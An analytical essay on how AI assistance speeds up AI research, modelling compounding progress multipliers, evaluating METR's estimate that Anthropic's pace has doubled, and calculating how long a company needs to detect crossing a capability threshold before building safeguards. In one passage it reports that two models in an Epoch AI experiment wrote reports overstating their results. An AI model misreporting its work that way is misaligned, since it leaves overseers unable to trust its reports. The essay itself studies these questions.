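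Competition also limits what a slowdown by one company can achieve. Anthropic gives this as a reason for no longer promising to act alone, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. If a competitor is two months behind, gets the same doubling from its own models and never slows down, it reaches the next threshold in month eight. The leading company gets there in month twelve if it recognises its own crossing at once and returns to its old pace, or in month nine if it misses the crossing for three months. The competitor is first either way, so the miss does not change when the capability first exists, but the leading company still loses three months of preparation. If the competitor were five months behind, the miss would bring the first arrival forward from month eleven to month nine.

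## When the uplift compounds, and what limits it

The uplift compounds when each new model helps more with research than the one it replaces, which makes the progress multiplier grow. A company that crosses a threshold at twice its old pace may be moving at three times its old pace by the time it recognises the crossing. The multiplier can also shrink as easy ideas run out and a shortage of chips delays the testing of new ones. The earlier calculations assumed a constant multiplier, which lies between these two cases.

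### A multiplier that changes with progress

Let *x* be the company's progress since the crossing, in baseline months, and *m*₀ the multiplier on the day of the crossing. Suppose the multiplier doubles with every *H* baseline months of progress. The rate of progress is then

d*x*/d*t* = *m*₀ · exp(*kx*), where *k* = ln 2 / *H*.

The exponential equals 1 at the crossing and 2 after *H* baseline months of progress. Moving the terms in *x* to one side and integrating from the day of the crossing gives (1 − exp(−*kx*))/*k* = *m*₀*t*, which rearranges to

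*x*(*t*) = −ln(1 − *k* · *m*₀ · *t*)/*k*.

The company reaches the next threshold when *x* equals *G*, which takes (1 − exp(−*kG*))/(*k* · *m*₀) calendar months.

In the usual example, the company's pace doubles at the crossing and the next threshold is twelve baseline months away. If the multiplier then doubles with every twelve baseline months of progress, the company reaches the next threshold in 4.3 months, compared with six at a constant doubled pace, and by then it is moving at four times its old rate. It makes 3.3 baseline months of progress during a detection delay of 1.5 months, and 7.4 during a delay of three months. Doubling the delay more than doubles the progress made before detection because the company moves faster in the second half of the delay.

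If the multiplier fades over time, *k* is negative. If it halves every twelve baseline months, the company reaches the next threshold in 8.7 months, by which point it has slowed to its old pace. During a three-month delay, it would make 5.2 baseline months of progress.

The table adds a faster and a slower kind of compounding. Progress is measured in baseline months, and the last column assumes that the company continues after it recognises that it has crossed the threshold.

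| Multiplier, starting at 2 | Months to the next threshold | Progress in a 1.5-month delay | Progress in a 3-month delay | Months of lead left after a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 baseline months | 3.2 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| Doubles every 12 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| Doubles every 24 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Stays constant | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Halves every 12 | 8.7 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

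Compounding makes little difference to how much progress goes unnoticed if the company recognises the crossing within six weeks, but a great deal if recognition takes three months. Suppose the multiplier doubles every twelve baseline months and safeguards take three months to build. Compounding then cuts the longest recognition delay the company can tolerate from three months to 1.3. If the company returns to its old pace as soon as it recognises the crossing, the limit falls from 4.5 months to 3.5.

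### Why the formula reaches infinity

In the main growing case, the formula gives infinite progress after 8.7 months. The first twelve baseline months take 4.3 calendar months, the next twelve take 2.2, and the next twelve take 1.1. Each step takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 8.7 months. The fading company also reaches its threshold after 8.7 months, but only because *G* and *H* are both twelve here.

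No company could do this, because it would have to build and deploy each improvement in less time than the last, with that time shrinking to zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Ord proves that when improvements arrive in separate rounds, progress can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many rounds before that date. If the generation time has any floor, progress stays finite, however large the gain from each round. In one of Ord's examples, an exponential equation like the one above reaches infinity when improvement is continuous, but only grows extremely fast when the rounds have a fixed length.

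Suppose the company in the example can raise its multiplier only when it finishes a new model, once every three months. It then reaches the next threshold after 5.1 months instead of 4.3. At month 8.7, when the formula gives infinite progress, it has made about 27 baseline months of progress. If the detection delay ends before the first new model is ready, the company makes no more progress during the delay than it would at a constant multiplier. The extra progress from compounding therefore depends partly on how many new models the company starts using in its research during the delay.

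Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, better pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of the whole system and soon stop producing gains if nothing else changes. Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through phases, with growth speeding up while AI shortens the generations, settling at a fast but steady rate once they can get no shorter, and finally leveling off. The lead-time multiplier would rise to a maximum and stay there for a while.

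A company can't easily tell from its own data how far growth will go. Ord shows that monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, continued forever, give a finite level at every date, though the first few months might look like the start of growth that reaches infinity. This uncertainty hardly matters for the next threshold. A company twelve baseline months away from it needs to know its pace over the coming months, and the formula can be accurate for those months even though it fails later.

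### Returns to research

Whether progress speeds up or fades once AI does all the research depends largely on the returns to research, *r*. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is harder. If it takes three times as much research as the last one, the doubled workforce needs one and a half times as long. If it takes only one and a half times as much, the workforce finishes in three quarters of the time. At *r* = 1, the research needed exactly doubles and the pace stays the same. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

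Each doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Because the workforce has also doubled, it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. Each doubling therefore takes 35% longer than the last when *r* is 0.7, and 63% as long when *r* is 3, which matches Forethought's figures.

An *r* below 1 rules out an explosion, but progress can still be fast enough to leave only a short lead time before the next capability threshold. In Forethought's example with *r* at 0.7, full automation initially cuts the doubling time to one month. Software then improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress slows further.

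Forethought's main evidence comes from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared such gains with growth in the number of researchers. If the number of researchers doubles every twelve months and efficiency every nine, for example, *r* is roughly 12/9, or 1.3. Epoch's central estimate of *r* for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Forethought considers these fields less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition, and reports that a preliminary Epoch analysis put the figure for language models at least as high.

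All of this evidence comes from years when researchers had a growing supply of chips, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have needed the extra hardware. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, which means the effect could be positive or negative.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% interval lies entirely above 1 in only one subfield. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make them too low. They also use the number of published authors as a proxy for research labour, which could bias them in either direction.

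The equation behind the calculation by Chan and colleagues is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) · *E*^*λ*.

Here *A* is software quality and *E* is research labour. A higher *λ* means that extra labour helps more, and a higher *β* means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Under full automation, labour grows in proportion to software quality. Replacing *E* with a multiple of *A* and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). This rate rises as software improves if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

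The central estimates average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. At these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues find that, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. A year's progress at the starting pace then takes about five weeks.

The arithmetic is right, but the value of *λ* is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Ord says the standard version of this model keeps *λ* at or below 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. Two companies with the same *r* can therefore accelerate at quite different rates.

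These figures also give a rough check on *H*. On the central estimates, the growth rate doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software quality, which is 11.5 months of progress at the old pace, or about 16 months if *λ* is 1. An *H* of twelve is thus a reasonable guess for a company that has fully automated its software research and gets all its progress from software. The historical estimates of *r* don't give a value of *H* for a company that still relies on human researchers.

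Such a company's multiplier could grow even if *r* were below 1. Each new model may take over tasks that people did before, which raises the multiplier until no tasks are left to hand over. After that, *r* determines whether the acceleration continues. A low estimate of *r* is therefore weak evidence that the multiplier will stay constant over the next few months.

### When experiments need more chips

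The strongest reason to expect a limit on the uplift is that AI can supply research labour but not, by itself, the chips to test ideas. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues similarly that the Manhattan Project would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued against an intelligence explosion, partly because progress depended too heavily on growing computing power to speed itself up, and partly because labs were so short of chips that they would not give billions of dollars' worth to automated researchers. The newsletter also expected no obvious acceleration. METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, which counts against that forecast, though the chip shortage could still stop the pace from rising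 much further.

How much the shortage matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. In Cotra's rough model, which gives the two equal weight, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips produces ten times as much useful research. More labour always helps in this model, but by less and less. If labour and experiments are instead needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, extra labour soon adds nothing.

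Forethought expects automated researchers to find ways around the compute limit. They could catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing experiments early and choose more informative ones. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Other work, such as writing better prompts or giving a model better tools, needs few chips.

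Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But if a company uses those algorithms to train a more capable model, it may need larger experiments to learn what works for that model, which could cancel out the saving. Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Whitfill and Wu which found, on limited data, that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody yet knows whether they do.

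Training time is another limit. Forethought suggests that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Repeating this would keep shortening the generation time until it reached Ord's floor, though each cut would leave less of the efficiency gain for improving capability.

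Only a low ceiling on the multiplier protects the company's lead time. Suppose the multiplier starts at 2 and doubles every twelve baseline months, as in the main example, but a chip shortage caps it at 3. The company then reaches the next threshold after 4.5 months instead of 4.3, a gain of about a week. With a cap of 2.5, it has five months. A chip shortage could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion and still add almost no time for a company that needs four months to build its safeguards.

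### Which parts of the loop recent evidence strengthens

METR's estimate led several forecasters to revise their views in November. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the evidence strongly supports the conclusion that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderately supports the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating after that.

To explain the difference, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages:

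- **From capability to labour.** A model with a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, does more useful research work. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the score brought a large rise in research labour.
- **From labour to total research effort.** This is where a shortage of chips would appear. Progress roughly doubled although the growth of computing power had not sped up. Davidson takes this to rule out the strictest bottleneck views, on which extra labour would have made little difference, but not a bottleneck that appears somewhat later.
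- **From research effort to capability.** Some of the recent speedup came from progress simply being easier than before, for instance through reinforcement learning. That makes this stage look a little stronger too.

Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup needs another explanation for it. Davidson points out that such a sceptic should become more confident in the last stage, since ordinary research must then have produced more progress than expected. This is a good point about the loop as a whole, but it is less reassuring about the future than about the past, because a method as fruitful as reinforcement learning may not come along again when the company needs it.

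Part of the case for a large rise in labour is that progress doubled. Inferring the rise from that doubling requires an assumption about how far labour can replace chips, so the doubling can't also be an independent test of that assumption. Direct measurements of how much work the models do would help to separate the size of the rise from labour's ability to replace chips.

Davidson concludes that AI progress may or may not keep accelerating once AI research is fully automated. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that the world could handle that.

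Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are more confident that the loop will take off. They take METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and convert it into a multiplier of about 1.7 from AI alone. That is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, in which AI research automates itself within a few years. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

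### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra raises the earlier four- to ninefold estimate of the uplift to labour to perhaps tenfold today, because several months at the faster pace have used up more of the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold, which would let them do a year's work in a month. If better models keep raising that figure and the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

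Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In the main growing case, the company's multiplier rises from 2 to 4 in 4.3 months. Under the rough assumptions used earlier, its AI systems would have to increase effective labour more than fivefold in that time, and even more to make up for the ideas already used.

The current trend may also be partly due to causes that won't repeat, such as the early gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds the overall picture grim but accepts that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the results could matter less than expected. METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how far ahead METR could look.

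Even very fast progress on one measure may not produce superintelligence. Ord points out that unlimited efficiency might still leave an AI system weak in fields where it cannot easily check whether an answer is good. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and performance elsewhere could level off.

Forecasters who have seen the same public evidence still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's update, puts the chance above 50%.

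They disagree about years in which compounding has had time to take effect. After three months, a company that started at a doubled pace has made 5.2 baseline months of progress if the multiplier fades as in the table, and six if it stays constant or rises only with a new model every three months. After a year, the company has made 15 baseline months of progress if the multiplier fades, 24 if it stays constant, and 59, or almost five years, if it rises with each new model.

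## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress

Most of the examples so far start from a doubled pace of progress. That figure comes largely from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR an unprecedented amount of internal data for the assessment, but the public can check only part of the result.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for data analysis. Brinsa adds that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

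The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. The index avoids this problem by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from all the results together, so it can score a model that was tested on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes.

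METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At the faster rate, Anthropic's models improve almost as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the data give different figures.

| Analysis | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
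| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR staff's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The confidence interval accounts only for errors in the scores of individual models. The wider spread comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Ability has no natural unit, so anyone building such an index has to decide how much harder the hardest tests are than the ones below them. If the gap is large, a model that starts to pass the hardest tests has improved a lot, and the recent slope is steep. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't show whether Anthropic sped up slightly or almost tripled its pace.

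METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Including unreleased models has the opposite effect on the estimate. METR dated each of these models by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

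The range of 1.3 to 3 in the last row of the table is a judgement by METR's staff, who were not unanimous. It is based partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion on it, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

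METR's judgement is more credible than an ordinary unverifiable claim for two reasons. First, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so the result did not just confirm what they already believed. Second, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, reported reaching many of the same conclusions, though he wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. McCandlish has seen the internal evidence but is not a neutral judge of it.

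### Why a twelvefold speedup can mean a doubled pace

Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speedup in their own work in informal Slack polls in October, where they voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The figure is also compatible with only a doubling of progress.

The assumptions Cotra used to infer a labour uplift from a doubled pace of progress can also be used to estimate the pace from the uplift. With twelve times the labour, algorithms improve √12 times as fast, or about 3.5 times. The other half of progress comes from chips and continues at its old rate, so *m* is the average of 1 and 3.5, or about 2.2. Some of that labour has to make up for the easy ideas already used, which brings *m* closer to 2.

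This makes the polls a poor way to measure *m*. If the real speedup was three and staff overstated it fourfold, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast and *m* would be about 1.4. A fourfold error in the poll therefore changes *m* fairly little, and people who already believe either value can cite the same answers as support.

People do misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with them. But METR had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey.

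AI can also increase people's speed more than the value of their work. In a broader survey of AI use in May, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to twofold increase in value. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Those tasks can be useful. According to one Anthropic researcher METR interviewed, coding up a single idea once cost a day or two of work, so some experiments were not worth the effort, whereas staff now try far more of them. Most of the extra ideas may still fail.

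### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is a more direct measure than a poll. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. The company adds that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), in an analysis on METR's website with which some colleagues there disagree, estimates how much more research such an increase would represent. The simplest version uses the formula

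*U* = *M*^*β*,

where *M* is the increase in code output, *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the labour uplift. *U* describes how much faster every researcher would have to work, at everything, to match the help from AI. With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, *U* is √8, or 2.83.

Kwa's calculation rests on four main assumptions:

- Researchers spent half of their time coding before AI.
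- A line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code.
- AI does not help with anything except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

The formula also assumes that code and other work are moderate substitutes, but the productivity estimate hardly depends on this. If they are poor substitutes, extra code is of little use without more thinking, so researchers cut their coding to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code about 23 times as fast, which makes them 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend 83% of their time on it, need to code only about five times as fast, and become 2.91 times as productive. The two results are close partly by luck, because poor substitutability implies faster coding but makes extra code less useful, and these effects happen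 to cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

The assumption about the value of new code is much weaker. AI may speed up simple scripts far more than difficult, important code, and Kwa finds that this reduces the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. Developers in METR's 2025 experiment added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. At Kwa's central estimate of 1.8, the real increase in code output is about 4.4-fold and the labour uplift is about two.

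Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of this increase, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of the period and the newer models are not much wordier. But staff may be writing a lot of code that is barely useful, such as an elaborate tool for a single check, and some of the extra code may go into Anthropic's products instead of its research. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5.

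Kwa converts labour uplift into research speed using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power. A labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. If this speedup applies to algorithms, and chips supply half of all progress as before, *m* was about 1.4 in the spring of 2026. The true value could be higher, since Kwa deliberately left out any help with reading, planning or analysis. A speedup of only 1.3 in that work would raise the labour uplift from 2.83 to 3.22.

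In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Even if the work Claude led took no human time, the staff could do only about 1.35 times as much as before, which by the same rough method gives an *m* of about 1.1. Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with the other 74%.

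### Other causes of a faster pace

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Better training methods are harder to rule out, because they doubled the pace of progress at least once before, when AI could do little research.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. Two straight lines fit each of these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

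The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

Responding to METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have had the same speedup as OpenAI, but later. The acceleration in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. On this view, each company's pace doubled once, when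 it learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

This is a serious alternative, and it would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, because OpenAI's faster progress since 2024 then counts as part of the old pace. It also means Anthropic's old pace was unusually slow for the industry, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration.

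Kwa's figures lend some further support to the view that AI alone didn't cause the change in Anthropic's pace. When the pace changed in late 2025, code output was only 2.5 times the old level. By the same formulas, that implies an *m* of about 1.1, far too little to double progress. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role at that point, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

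METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has stayed close to double throughout, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, because new training methods often bring their largest gains early and the easy ideas run out, but it would be a convenient coincidence. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how large AI's share was.

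A large new model could also have caused part of the apparent acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the data quite well. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with lasting acceleration. A company whose next threshold is twelve baseline months away would have 7.4 months at a multiplier of 1.63 and 6.3 months at 1.9, a modest difference.

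If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's next threshold still arrives early, but not because of a missed AI research capability. Better data could help distinguish the explanations. A single improvement in training should make the trend line steeper but then leave it straight, as it did at OpenAI. If the line keeps getting steeper as AI does more of the research, AI becomes the more likely cause.

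### Well-specified tasks and research judgement

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The doubling applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, on which all developers have made very fast progress.

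A short doubling time does not by itself show a recent acceleration. METR's original graph, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. For the newest models, the doubling time had already fallen to about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Going from 4 months to 3.6 increases the pace by only about 11%, and METR has changed its set of tasks since then. These results cover public models from the whole industry, so they are compatible with a larger acceleration inside Anthropic but don't confirm it.

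The same update reported much weaker results on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the part of research where someone has to decide what is worth doing before there are results to grade.

Work inside companies is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 18 months. A constant gap would not affect *m*, because ability on benchmarks and ability on real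 work would be improving at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that benchmarks overstate both how well AI does real work and how fast it is improving at it.

Models have also done poorly when they had to do research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar result. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions,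 but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both answers.

Such failures are consistent with a doubled pace, because people at Anthropic still choose most of the ideas. When a researcher has a good idea, a model can save them weeks by writing the code and running the experiment, even if it could never have come up with the idea. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

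But AI's weak judgement may limit how much further *m* can rise. Suppose choosing ideas and interpreting results takes a tenth of a researcher's time, and AI does everything else instantly. The labour uplift then cannot exceed ten, and under the assumptions used for the polls *m* cannot exceed about 2.1. To go beyond that, AI's judgement would have to improve, or AI would have to make good judgement less necessary by testing many mediocre ideas. Testing that many ideas needs a lot of computing power, which is already scarce.

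### The range of *m* that the evidence supports

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace is a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's total pace of progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026. Narrowing the range would require choices about the index that the data cannot settle. The public evidence favours the lower half of the range, with estimates of 1.4 when all developers are included and 1.63 if Mythos was partly a single jump. The case for 2 or more depends more heavily on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

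If 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, a total pace of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate corresponds to an *m* of about 1.2 to 2.6, and a doubled pace to about 1.8. Lorica calls the 80% estimate tentative, and if nostalgebraist's explanation is right, *m* could be close to 1. It could also be higher than these figures if progress would have slowed by now without AI.

In the usual example with a three-month detection delay, a company would have between one month and just over six months of lead time under METR's range for the total pace. This assumes the next threshold depends on abilities that improve as fast as benchmark scores. A threshold that requires good research judgement, such as OpenAI's superhuman research scientist, could be considerably further away. No comparable outside estimate exists for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's figure is a poor guide to theirs because Anthropic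 had an unusually slow start.

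## How long an uplift can go unnoticed

The earlier tables use the same three-month detection delay for every company, whatever its multiplier. An obvious objection is that people would surely notice within weeks if AI tripled the pace of progress, so only small uplifts could stay hidden for long. The losses at high multipliers would then be much smaller than in the tables.

The objection works only if the company notices larger uplifts much sooner. Excess progress is (*m* − 1)*D*. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 3 makes *m* − 1 four times as large, so the company makes less excess progress at the higher multiplier only if it notices the uplift more than four times as fast.

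Davidson expected that once a lab had measured a speedup, it would be "pretty obvious to people in the lab" whether AI was the cause. To detect the speedup itself, Davidson relied on regular measurements and, in case of a sudden acceleration, on a test such as whether a new model could do ten AI research tasks on its own. If the model couldn't do five of them, the lab could argue that it would not speed up progress dramatically, though it might still raise the pace by half. If it passed, a few employees could try it in a controlled experiment. Today's models do many research tasks on their own, so such a test would probably flag every new one, and the company would again have to rely on measuring its pace.

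### Waiting for the trend to steepen

Suppose a company's only signal is its models' scores on a capability index. Scores rise by *g* points a year before the uplift and *mg* points a year after it, so the trend steepens by (*m* − 1)*g*. Individual scores typically differ from the trend by *σ* points. The company scores *f* models a year at regular intervals and fits a straight line to all the scores since the crossing.

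The standard error of the fitted slope measures how far it is likely to be from the true one. To find it, divide *σ* by the square root of the sum of squared distances between each model's date and the average date. In *D* years the company scores *fD* models, and for evenly spaced dates the average squared distance is *D*²/12. The sum is therefore *fD*³/12, and the standard error is

*σ*√(12/(*fD*³)).

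*D* is cubed because waiting longer adds models and spreads them over a longer period. Doubling the wait cuts the standard error by almost two thirds.

The company detects the uplift when the trend has steepened by *z* standard errors. Setting (*m* − 1)*g* equal to *z* times the standard error and solving for *D* gives

*D* = (12*z*²*σ*²/(*f*(*m* − 1)²*g*²))^(1/3).

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so *g* is 14. The example assumes *σ* is 2 and *f* is 12, and sets *z* at 2, a common cutoff for statistical significance. The last column uses the earlier gap of twelve baseline months and assumes the company continues at its new pace.

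| Multiplier *m* | Detection delay | Excess progress (baseline months) | Total progress before detection (baseline months) | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.3 months | 4.1 | 12.4 | None |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.8 months |
| 3 | 3.3 months | 6.6 | 9.8 | 0.7 months |

The company notices larger uplifts sooner, but not soon enough to keep excess progress from rising. Making *m* − 1 four times as large shortens the delay by a factor of only 2.5. Excess progress is proportional to the cube root of *m* − 1, so making *m* − 1 eight times as large doubles excess progress.

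Total progress before detection hardly depends on the multiplier. For any multiplier from 1.5 to 10, it equals between about 10 and 12.5 months of progress at the old pace, and it is lowest when the pace triples. At ten times the old pace, the company would notice within six weeks, but by then it would have just used up the whole gap.

### How far to trust the example

The noise and the number of models are assumptions. For most record-setting models, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of roughly 1.5 to 3 points on either side of the score, which corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.9 to 1.8. Models also deviate from the trend for reasons other than measurement error, such as their size, so a *σ* of 2 is a reasonable guess. If *σ* were 1, the delay at a doubled pace would fall to 3.3 months.

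Twelve models a year is a high estimate. In the 21 months to June 2026, 13 models set a new record on the index, or about 7.5 a year for the whole industry. At that rate, the delay at a doubled pace would be 6.1 months. A company can also score models that set no record, but scores from small, cheap models provide little information about the frontier.

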